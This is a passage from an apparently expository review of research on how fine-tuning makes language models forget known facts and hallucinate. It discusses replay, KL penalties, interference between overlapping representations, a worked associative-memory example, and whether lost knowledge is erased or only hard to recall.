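Chen and colleagues repeated the test with trivia that Llama knew before any fine-tuning. This test is closer to the factual forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues study. The table shows accuracy in per cent on these facts after training on four datasets.

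| Later training | No countermeasure | General text mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from LAMA | 16.5 | 55.9 |
| Facts from EntityQuestions | 20.7 | 57.5 |
| Maths problems from GSM8K | 24.7 | 11.0 |
| Conversations from UltraChat | 56.6 | 23.4 |

Adding general text to the training helped the model retain many known facts while it learned new ones, but increased the loss of known facts when it learned maths or conversation. Part of that loss may be a change in how the model formats its answers, because the test accepts only exact matches. The score counts only correct answers, so it doesn't measure how often the model hallucinated.

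A developer without access to the pretraining data can have the model write a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start-of-text marker and let it continue. It produced passages that resembled pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial report, an account of the Cinderella story and Python code. They then fine-tuned the model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and added a KL penalty for changing its predictions on these passages.

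The penalty almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. It worked equally well with passages from the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. But ordinary next-token training on the OLMo passages increased forgetting, perhaps because the model had to learn another kind of text. Replay seems to work better when it preserves the model's old predictions than when it trains the model to imitate old or similar data.

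Replay cannot fully prevent forgetting when the model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish. Even with a KL penalty on self-generated text, it could not improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, although a model with far less pretraining could. They used models this small in most of their experiments and did not measure hallucination in any experiment.

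The replay studies' results for LoRA also differ from those of Kaplan and colleagues. Chen and colleagues found that a model kept 83% of the trivia facts after fine-tuning with a version of LoRA, and 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on mathematical text learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning. The effect of LoRA appears to depend heavily on the task and settings.

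### When a penalty on outputs fails

Penalising changes to a model's outputs doesn't always prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues tried a KL penalty on their trivia facts, and accuracy ended at 39%, compared with 38% without it. They say only that the penalty compared the model's outputs with those of "the original reference model". If that was the model from before the first round of fine-tuning, it had never learned the facts that the penalty was supposed to protect.

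The choice of questions on which the penalty is applied may matter as much as the choice of reference. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on five recent image-reasoning datasets, one after another, using several kinds of reinforcement learning. With GRPO and no penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 59.3% when measured just after it learned each dataset, but 48.5% after it had trained on all five. With a KL penalty, the figures were 58.7% and 52.2%. The penalty somewhat helped this model, but across three model sizes it reduced new learning without consistently improving final accuracy.

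Luo and colleagues explain that GRPO applies the penalty only to questions from the new task. This limits changes to the answers on those questions, while answers on older tasks remain free to change. They prove that the expected loss of reward on an old task is at most

B √(HD / 2),

where B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token between the old and new models on questions from the old task. If B is 1, H is 100 and D is 0.0002, the loss is at most 0.1. A small divergence on questions from the new task gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar.

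This could explain why self-distillation worked for Kaplan and colleagues. They also applied the penalty to the new training data, but half of that data was known facts, and the held-out questions were of the same kinds. Marek and colleagues applied their penalty to text resembling what the model had learned in pretraining. Chen and colleagues' second set of facts came from a different dataset, so a penalty on it may have done little to preserve the first.

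Old data is often unavailable, so Luo and colleagues developed CPO, which penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It raised final accuracy to 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best of the other reinforcement learning methods. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%. Weight penalties can therefore work when the developer has a good record of which weights matter, which Kaplan and colleagues did not have for pretraining.

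Luo and colleagues also ran POPE, the test for invented objects in images. The original model scored 87.2%, and the model trained with CPO scored 87.1%. GSPO, which had the highest final accuracy of the other reinforcement learning methods, lowered the score to 80.8%. The model trained with SFT had the lowest final accuracy on the five datasets (40.3%), but it scored 84.6% on POPE, higher than with any reinforcement learning method except CPO.

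## How could one mechanism produce both?

Learning a new fact could push a model towards a wrong answer to an old question, so one change to the weights would cause both the forgetting and the false statement. Kaplan and colleagues attribute most of the errors in their experiments to this effect, which they call interference. Learning one fact damages another stored fact when their internal representations overlap. After a model learns that an invented town called Bergadena is in Greece, it may start placing Milan in Greece too. In their experiments, new facts about familiar-looking names do far more damage than new facts about random codes. Their mathematical account explains much of this pattern, but it fails one test against their own data.

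### Invented towns and random codes

Kaplan and colleagues built two training sets of invented places, both using the single question "Which country is X located in?" For one set, they made name-like places by splitting real place names into tokens and recombining them, discarding any result that matched a real place. "Bergadena", for example, combines Bergamo and Pasadena. For the other set, they used random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" as names. They assigned each place a real country at random, using every country about equally often, so the two sets differed only in their place names.

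The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 learned all the new facts in every version of the experiment. With a million places that had name-like labels, its accuracy on held-out known facts fell by 39 points. When the places were labeled with codes, accuracy fell by no more than 4 points for any number of places from a thousand to a million. These drops barely changed when Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries used as answers with invented country names or codes. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with a million name-like labels and by 4 points with a million codes.

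They also made two intermediate kinds of place by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with pieces of code. They used cosine similarity to measure how much each kind overlapped with real cities. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The table gives the average similarity in the model's last layer before fine-tuning, and the forgetting after training on 10,000 facts of each kind.

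| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The overlap existed before fine-tuning, so the forgetting can't have caused it. A simple classifier trained to recognise cities from the model's internal representations ranked the four kinds in the same order.

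The experiment doesn't show what sort of similarity matters. Kaplan and colleagues call the overlap semantic, but Bergadena resembles Bergamo in spelling, and the model has no other information about Bergadena. Two real towns with similar histories and unrelated names might interfere less. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) looked at which examples a model had forgotten after earlier fine-tuning. They found that simple statistical patterns in this data predicted later forgetting better than learned semantic relationships did. Similarity of meaning may therefore be a poor guide to which facts a model will forget.

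### Old places move inside the model

Kaplan and colleagues also tracked the model's representations of the held-out places at layer 14 of 28. They defined drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between a place's representation before and during fine-tuning. In the first epoch, drift rose to about 5% (a rotation of about 18 degrees) whatever the model was learning, probably because it was learning the answer format. Drift stayed near 5% when the model learned codes, but reached about 11% (about 27 degrees) when it learned 10,000 name-like places. With self-distillation, drift stayed near 5% even for name-like places.

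The old places also moved relative to one another, which a uniform shift of the group would not have caused. On average, they moved away from the new places, which is a little surprising if errors about Milan arise because it becomes more like Bergadena. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the new names form their own clusters and push their neighbours sideways.

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, found similar disruption when they edited single facts. They trained a small model on artificial facts about 2,048 entities arranged in rings, and its internal representations took on the ring structure. Editing one fact also distorted the representations of other entities, and did so more when the edit moved an entity further around the ring. They saw comparable effects in Llama and Mamba models, for example with the days of the week.

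Both studies show that representations change when models fail to recall old facts, but neither rules out a common cause for the change and the failure. Drift at layer 14 might be an effect of the damage rather than its cause.

### Why a full memory is an unlikely cause

Alternatively, the model may run out of room and have to overwrite old facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold 3 billion bits.

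A million new facts would take up little of that space. Choosing one of 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million answers need about 8 million bits. Even if the model also stored all the codes in full, at 32 bits each, the total would be about 40 million bits, or just over 1% of the estimated capacity.

The near-absence of forgetting with a million codes counts strongly against a single storage limit for the whole model. If pretraining had already filled the model, even a small addition would displace something, and a random code should need at least as much room as a name made from familiar pieces. The contrast between codes and names also counts against the idea that the model merely learns to answer beyond its knowledge, since training on either set would teach that habit.

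A model could still run out of room in one part of its representation space. For example, place names might fill one part while codes use another that is mostly empty. This would be hard to distinguish from interference. Very small models can also run out of room altogether, which seems to have happened to Marek and colleagues' 6-million-parameter model when it got worse at English as it learned Spanish.

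### Facts in a single matrix

Kaplan and colleagues explain why overlap matters by treating the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, a matrix that returns an answer when multiplied by a question. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces this construction to Teuvo Kohonen's 1972 work.

Each subject x, such as Milan, has a key kₓ, which is the model's internal representation of it. Each possible answer y, such as Italy, has a vector u_y. Both have d numbers. The memory is a sum over all stored facts:

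W = Σₓ u_f(x) kₓᵀ,

where f(x) is the stored answer for x. Each term is a d by d matrix formed by multiplying every number in the answer vector by every number in the key. The score of answer y for subject x is

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ,

and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

If all keys have length 1, multiplying W by Milan's key returns the vector for Italy, plus every other stored answer multiplied by the overlap between its key and Milan's. These extra terms vanish if the keys are at right angles, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d such keys. Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) that with random, slightly overlapping keys, the matrix can store close to d² facts, provided each subject has a different answer. However, the overlaps add noise to what the matrix returns. According to *Understanding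 Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025), this noise grows in proportion to the number of stored facts and shrinks as the keys have more dimensions.

Fine-tuning writes new facts into the same matrix. For a new subject j with correct answer a, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of answer y is p_y − 1 if y is correct and p_y if it isn't, where p_y is the model's probability for y. One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore adds

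ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_jᵀ,

where ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities. The step adds the correct answer, subtracts what the model currently expects, and attaches the result to the new subject's key.

For an old subject h, the same step changes the score of answer y by

u_yᵀ ΔW k_h = η [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × [k_j · k_h].

The first bracket, the answer term, gives the direction and strength of the push on each answer. The second, the key overlap, determines how much of that push reaches the old subject. If the keys are at right angles, the old fact doesn't change.

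This is a special case of the gradient dot product that governs forgetting in general. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* uses a version that applies to any network and measures the overlap between the gradients of the model's scores for two examples.

### A worked example

Let the vector for Italy be (1, 0) and the vector for Greece (0, 1). Milan's key is (1, 0), and the only stored fact is that Milan is in Italy. The matrix W is then

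| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1 | 0 |
| Greece | 0 | 0 |

For Milan, Italy scores 1 and Greece 0.

Let Bergadena's key be (0.8, 0.6), so its overlap with Milan's is 0.8. Before training on Bergadena, its scores are 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, which give probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. If we then train the model to answer "Greece", the correction u_a − ū is (0, 1) − (0.69, 0.31) = (−0.69, 0.69). A step of size 1 lowers Milan's score for Italy by 0.69 × 0.8 = 0.55 and raises its score for Greece by the same amount.

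The table compares this with training on a code whose key, (0.28, 0.96), has an overlap of only 0.28 with Milan's. Each row starts from the original matrix.

| New fact | Milan: Italy | Milan: Greece | New place: Italy | New place: Greece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Bergadena is in Greece | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| The code is in Greece | 0.84 | 0.16 | −0.29 | 0.57 |

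The model learns both new facts, but only the one about Bergadena makes it place Milan in Greece. A real training step is much smaller, so this single step represents many.

Like the two-weight network described earlier, the matrix could have stored both facts. With rows (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), it gives Italy for Milan and Greece for Bergadena.

The example also shows how interference can cause hallucination as well as forgetting. Milan's link to Italy gets weaker while its link to Greece gets stronger, and if the link to Greece becomes the stronger of the two, the memory returns Greece instead of Italy. Unlike a chatbot, however, this memory cannot decline to answer, because it always returns the answer with the highest score.

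### From one new fact to a million

With many new facts, the pushes on Milan add up. Kaplan and colleagues assume that the answer vectors point in random directions, so the pushes partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. The typical size of the total then grows with the square root of the summed squared overlaps,

S_h = ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_M²,

where M is the number of new facts and ρ_j is the overlap between new key j and the old key.

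The model forgets an old fact when the push towards a rival answer exceeds the fact's margin, m_h, which is the lead of the correct answer over the runner-up before fine-tuning. Approximating the random part of the push with a bell curve gives

probability of forgetting ≈ g(m_h / (η √(S_h / d))),

where g is a decreasing function. There is also a systematic push towards the new answers. Kaplan and colleagues leave it out of this formula because, under their assumptions, it stays bounded and fades as the model learns the new facts.

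The formula implies that forgetting rises with the number of new facts and their overlap, and falls when the old fact has a large margin. The effect of margin fits their finding that accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown than on HighlyKnown facts. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in small networks trained on artificial data. Features with weak representations and high overlap were the most vulnerable, while strong ones often survived despite the overlap.

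### Why penalising outputs works better than penalising weights

A weight penalty limits the size of an update regardless of which old facts the update affects. In the worked example, the update for Bergadena has a total size of 0.98 and the update for the code has a total size of 0.81, so a weight penalty would restrain them about equally. But the Bergadena update moves Milan's scores more than three times as far as the code update does.

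An output penalty increases when the model's answers change. Suppose the training data also includes Turin, whose key is close to Milan's. An update that pushes the answer for Turin towards Greece raises the penalty, so training has to reach a solution that disturbs Turin less. That solution also disturbs Milan less, because the two keys are similar.

Kaplan and colleagues tested this using 10,000 name-like places. SFT caused about 10 points of forgetting, with or without a weight penalty whose gradients were as large as self-distillation's. Forgetting fell to about 3 points when they applied the self-distillation penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of about 150,000. With 76 random tokens, it stayed at about 10.

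This suggests the penalty works by preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers, such as Italy ahead of Greece. But the random-token version is an imperfect control because it also trains the student to match meaningless differences between unlikely tokens.

In other experiments, changes in output probabilities predicted forgetting only roughly. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that forgetting followed the KL divergence from the original model on the new task, but left open whether interference or limited capacity was responsible. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, and some models with a larger divergence forgot less.

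### Does the formula fit the results?

The formula ranks the four kinds of place correctly when the number of facts is the same, but not when it differs. Kaplan and colleagues argue that S_h grows slowly for codes because codes overlap least with real places. But the average overlap is still 0.45, which is about 0.2 when squared, so S_h is about 200,000 for a million codes and only about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places. Under the formula, the codes should therefore cause far more forgetting than the names, but they cause a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names.

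We can see how large the discrepancy is by using the tail of a bell curve for g and fitting the one remaining constant to the four results for 10,000 facts. The last two rows of the table extend the same curve to a million facts.

| New facts | S_h | Forgetting from the curve (points) | Measured forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 codes | 2,000 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 names, two tokens replaced | 3,400 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
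| 10,000 names, one token replaced | 4,100 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 names | 5,000 | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| 1,000,000 names | 500,000 | 45 | 39 |
| 1,000,000 codes | 200,000 | 42 | At most 4 |

The curve fits the first five rows surprisingly well but is wrong by a factor of ten in the last. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the formula predicts which of two conditions causes more forgetting, not how much. But it also ranks the fourth and last rows in the wrong order.

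#### Would centring the keys help?

The problem may be the use of raw cosines. Internal representations in language models tend to share a large common component, which makes even unrelated words look similar. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that the average representations of different tokens in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 form a cloud far from the origin, and subtracted the cloud's centre before computing cosines. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in some models, a few dimensions dominate the cosine between any two tokens. Much of the 0.45 may therefore come from what codes and cities share with all other text.

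Kaplan and colleagues do not centre the keys in their measurements or in their derivation. The derivation doesn't allow it, because a gradient step multiplies the raw keys. A version that followed how the corrections change during training, instead of adding up one step per fact, might allow it. The component common to all the keys passes the same push to every subject, which amounts to a general bonus or penalty for each country. Once the model's average predictions match how often each country appears in the training data, the corrections add up to roughly zero and this push stops. After that, only the distinctive parts of the keys would continue to interfere.

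Whether centring gives the right order depends on the size of the common component. If it contributes 0.44 to every cosine, the remaining overlaps are 0.01 for codes and 0.27 for names. S_h is then 100 for a million codes and about 730 for 10,000 names, which is the right order. If it contributes 0.35, the overlaps are 0.10 and 0.36, and S_h is 10,000 for the codes and about 1,300 for the names, which is wrong again. In this simple calculation, the order is right only if the contribution is between about 0.42 and 0.47, and the appendices contain no measurement that shows whether it is.

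*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) offers another possible measure. It studied methods that edit individual facts in a model, and showed that the damage to other facts depends on how much their keys overlap after "whitening", which rescales the keys so that no direction dominates. In several families of language model, most whitened overlaps were close to zero, but a few were large. If the same measure applied to fine-tuning, most of the million codes might barely affect the real cities, and a few with large overlaps might cause most of the damage. But the whitening comes from the formula these editing methods use, and an ordinary gradient step doesn't include it.

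#### The other assumptions

None of the other assumptions in the appendices removes the discrepancy. The derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that none of them shares the old fact's answer. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their data violates both conditions, because countries repeat. Repetition loosens the formula's bound on the random push. With 200 countries, each appears about 50 times among 10,000 facts but 5,000 times among a million, so the bound is looser for a million facts, where the formula already predicts too much forgetting.

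They also assume that answer vectors point in random directions. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that these vectors are spread almost evenly around their own centre, which is some distance from the origin. This offset doesn't matter here, because a shift common to all answers cancels out in u_a − ū and changes every answer's score equally.

Reading the keys at another layer would help only if codes overlapped much less with cities there. If the overlap for names stayed at 0.71, the overlap for codes would have to be below 0.07. When Kaplan and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a name in the middle layers, every kind of place had almost the maximum possible similarity to real cities. They also extend the derivation to facts stored across several matrices, but forgetting still increases with the raw overlaps in each matrix.

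Finally, the derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed, but they moved in the drift experiment. Learning name-like places may do some of its damage by moving the keys of old places, an effect the formula leaves out. The experiments with names and codes are good evidence that overlap matters, but the formula does not yet explain why a million codes do so little harm.

### Which hallucinations could interference cause?

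Interference could explain internal hallucinations about facts that a model gave correctly before fine-tuning, when the new training data contains similar subjects. It doesn't explain errors about facts the model never learned. Nichani and colleagues describe such errors in the same kind of memory. Early in training, their simplified model goes through what they call a hallucination stage, in which it answers from the type of question alone. Asked for a country's capital, it would name a capital without regard to the country.

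#### Evidence from images

Researchers have studied forgetting and interference in image models, but they do not appear to have shown that forgetting leads to hallucination through interference. The closest study of forgetting, *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026), trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time and tracked the internal features it used for each pair. Accuracy on earlier pairs fell as training continued, but the overlap between features stayed largely stable. The features mostly faded, meaning the model represented them more weakly. Overlap was higher in a second version, where the model had to choose among classes from different pairs. Kaplan and colleagues cite this study in support of interference, but its main image experiment points to fading as the cause of forgetting.

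Masip and colleagues also argue that forgetting is worst when two tasks are moderately similar, because very different tasks use separate features and very similar ones use the same features in the same way. The case of very similar tasks fits the answer term in the formula, since a new fact with an overlapping key and the same answer would strengthen the old fact.

Overlap can also cause external hallucinations without any forgetting. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) proposed that models make mistakes about scenes with several objects because the representations of those objects interfere with one another. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested a similar idea in versions of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma. After subtracting the overall average, they found a direction inside each model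 for each colour and shape. Swapping these directions could make a model describe a red flower as blue. When concepts overlapped more, the models tended to make more errors or be less confident in searching for objects or comparing colours. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) also attributes such errors in Qwen2.5-VL to partly overlapping representations.

These models made their mistakes without further training, when objects in the same image interfered with each other during processing. In the experiments with place names, the interference was between facts and involved changes to the model's weights. To connect the two kinds of interference, researchers could fine-tune a vision-language model on invented objects that resemble familiar ones to different degrees, then test whether its false claims about the familiar objects increase with the resemblance.

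## Is forgotten knowledge erased or only out of reach?

Some forgotten knowledge is only out of reach. In several experiments, a model that had stopped giving correct answers gave them again after researchers changed its prompt or made a small edit to its weights. Other knowledge fades as training continues. For most hallucinations that fine-tuning causes, researchers do not yet know whether the knowledge faded or is only out of reach.

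One proposal is that hallucination and forgetting share a cause. That cause would be lost information if new facts overwrite old ones, but it may be recall failure if the old facts survive. A developer has to teach an overwritten fact again, while a better prompt may be enough for a fact that is only hard to recall.

Kaplan and colleagues accept that interference between facts may damage a model's access to a fact without erasing it. They add that self-distillation may protect both the fact and the access to it, so its success doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning damages the fact itself or the model's access to it.

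### Restoring old tasks with a prompt

Sun and colleagues use the term "pseudo forgetting" for cases where a model keeps an ability but the usual instruction no longer activates it. They trained five language models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on 15 classification tasks one after another. The models learned to write a rationale before each answer. By the end of the sequence, they had lost between 12 and 53 points on earlier tasks. When asked whether one sentence followed from another, one model answered "Health and Wellness", a label from a later task on sorting questions by topic.

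The researchers then gave the models the opening of a correct rationale and let them finish it. On two of the sentence tasks, this restored performance to its old level, but the largest model needed the first 40% of the rationale and the smallest needed 80%. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the openings gave away the answer. It flagged about 5% of cases for the first 20% of the rationale, about 25% for the first 40%, and 70% for the first 60%. Much of the full recovery may therefore have come from hints in the rationale. With only the first 20%, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters recovered part of their lost performance.

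In another test, the researchers took 100 questions per task that the model had answered correctly before the later training but now got wrong. A program then searched for meaningless suffixes to add to the instruction, such as one that mixed "April" and "Pub Final" with rows of exclamation marks. The suffixes restored more than 90% of the correct answers, and 100% for Mistral-7B on one of the sentence tasks.

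These rates are weaker evidence than they seem. The program searched for a separate suffix for each question, guided by either the correct answer or the first 20% of a correct rationale. The search method comes from research on attacks that make chatbots write things they would normally refuse to, so it can push a model towards many different outputs. That sentence task also has only three possible labels. Sun and colleagues do not report testing whether the same search could just as easily make the model choose a wrong label. If it could, a 100% recovery rate would be little evidence of what the model had kept.

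They also found that the models relied less on the instruction when they wrote incorrect rationales. Their remedy is replay, with more old examples for the tasks whose instructions have lost the most effect. They score each old task by

R = (perplexity of the correct rationale after forgetting, given the instruction) / (perplexity of the same rationale before forgetting, without the instruction).

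Perplexity is high when a model assigns a text low probability, so a high R means the instruction no longer leads the model to the right reasoning. Each task's share of the replayed data is its R divided by the sum of R over all old tasks. If three old tasks have R values of 1, 2 and 5, they make up 12.5%, 25% and 62.5% of the replayed data. The table shows forgetting in points.

| Model | No replay | Equal replay for every task | Replay weighted by R |
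|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 53.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 11.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Llama2-7B | 17.9 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama2-13B | 13.5 | 4.7 | 3.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from replay itself, and the weighting adds one to three points. Sun and colleagues take the success of equal replay as support for pseudo forgetting, but replay during training would also help if the new tasks were overwriting the old abilities.

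### Wrong format or wrong content

*SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for vision-language models. It calls forgetting "superficial" when the model answers in the wrong format, for instance with a word or image coordinates when the question asks for an option's letter. Forgetting is "essential" when the format is right but the content is wrong.

They trained LLaVA-1.5 on eight image tasks, one after another. To reduce superficial forgetting, they rewrote 20% of each dataset into four other question formats, so that every task included yes/no questions, multiple choice, short answers, and brief and detailed explanations. To reduce essential forgetting, they identified the largest 2% of weight changes for each task and penalised later changes to those weights. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

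| Training | Just after learning each task | After all eight tasks | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary low-rank adapters | 70.2 | 41.6 | −28.6 |
| With varied formats | 68.1 | 47.9 | −20.3 |
| With varied formats and the weight penalty | 69.0 | 58.6 | −10.5 |

Varying the formats removed about 8 of the 29 points of forgetting, and the effect was far larger on some tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the model scored 3% on multiple-choice science questions, worse than guessing. With varied formats, it scored 74.5%, so ordinary fine-tuning had evidently left most of the knowledge intact but made the model answer in a form the test could not accept.

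Superficial forgetting mostly produces unusable answers rather than hallucinations, but some errors are hard to classify. After training on ImageNet, the model answered "Maillot", an ImageNet category, when a question called for a number. Chen, Cong and colleagues count this as superficial forgetting, but the answer was false as well as in the wrong format.

They also treat essential forgetting as a true loss of knowledge, but their measurements can't establish that. A model may answer in the right format, get the content wrong and still store the correct answer. Researchers need evidence other than the model's answer to tell whether the knowledge is still there.

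### Facts that models store but do not state

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models store more facts than they express. They asked versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it.

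The researchers define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can be external, such as the probability that the model would generate the answer, or internal, from a simple classifier applied to the model's activations. The researchers trained this classifier on other questions, so it could not have learned the answers from its training. The table shows the scores for some of the answers Gemma gave when asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus.

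| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The generation probabilities rank the correct answer higher in three pairs, and the classifier does so in all eight. Gemma probably confused the bus with a BMW engine also called the B58, and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

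Across the three models, the classifier's knowledge score averaged 40% higher than the best external method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

This shows that a model can recognise an answer it almost never gives. However, the classifier might use general clues, such as which companies make buses. Choosing the answer it scored highest among the 1,000 samples also raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

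### Missing facts or failed recall?

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without looking at the models' activations. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer, then had it either continue the text or answer a question. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were correct.

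The recall test consisted of four questions, asked without the article. Two asked for the answer directly, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed the fact, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model had to answer all four correctly to count as knowing the fact.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models could reason before answering, they still failed to recall 11–12%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion, while recall failures became more common.

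The difficulty with obscure facts was mainly in recalling them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-read fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones.

The scoring makes the gap between storage and recall look larger, because a model counts as storing a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as recalling it only if it answers all four questions correctly. Even so, GPT-5 failed the direct questions alone for about 17% of the facts it had stored. The article text may also help a model work out an answer it has not stored, although the researchers tried to exclude easily guessed facts.

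*Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?* (2023) attributed only 6 of 46 factual errors to failed recall and the rest to facts that ChatGPT had not memorised. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to recall. The two studies used different tests, but we would expect this increase if newer models store more facts without becoming equally good at recalling them.

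### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps with questions that need no deduction. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, so each model's weights were the same in both conditions. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions and counted how many questions got at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this number for every model, and nearly doubled it for Qwen on one of the two question sets.

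Part of the benefit comes simply from producing more text before the answer. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original reasoning. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one question set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. On the first set, text of about 2,000 tokens helped most, and much longer text helped less.

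Recalling related facts also helps. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers collected the facts from each piece of reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. These facts helped more than meaningless text of the same length.

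But reasoning can also introduce errors. On the first question set, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this difference is due to harder questions, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

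### What would distinguish failed recall from overwriting?

Research on pseudo forgetting and hidden knowledge shows that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the right one. Sun and colleagues know that their models once performed the old tasks, but most of those tasks involve choosing a label. The studies of hidden knowledge do test individual facts, but they use finished models, so they don't show whether those models ever recalled the facts more easily. Calderon and colleagues suggest that learning new facts after pretraining may be one reason models can't express what they know, but they did not test this.

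If recall failure is what hallucination and forgetting have in common, facts lost in fine-tuning should be easier to recover than overwritten ones.

| Test on facts lost in fine-tuning | If recall failed | If training overwrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt or let the model reason | Many answers return | Few return |
| Retrain briefly on other old facts | Many of the untested facts return too | Mainly the retrained facts return |
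| Rank possible answers using the model's activations | The old answer often comes first | It does no better than for a fact the model never learned |

Each test needs a control with facts the model never learned, because reasoning also helps models guess. Calderon and colleagues found that models designed to reason, when they used reasoning, gave correct answers for 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and for 5–20% of the facts they had not stored.

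Interference can erase knowledge or only put it out of reach. In the earlier example with two cities, learning that Bergadena is in Greece left Milan with a score of 0.45 for Italy and 0.55 for Greece, so the memory gave the wrong country for Milan. Subtracting 0.2 from every city's score for Greece would put Milan back in Italy and keep Bergadena in Greece, which shows that the memory still held enough information to place Milan correctly.

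### Tests on facts lost in fine-tuning

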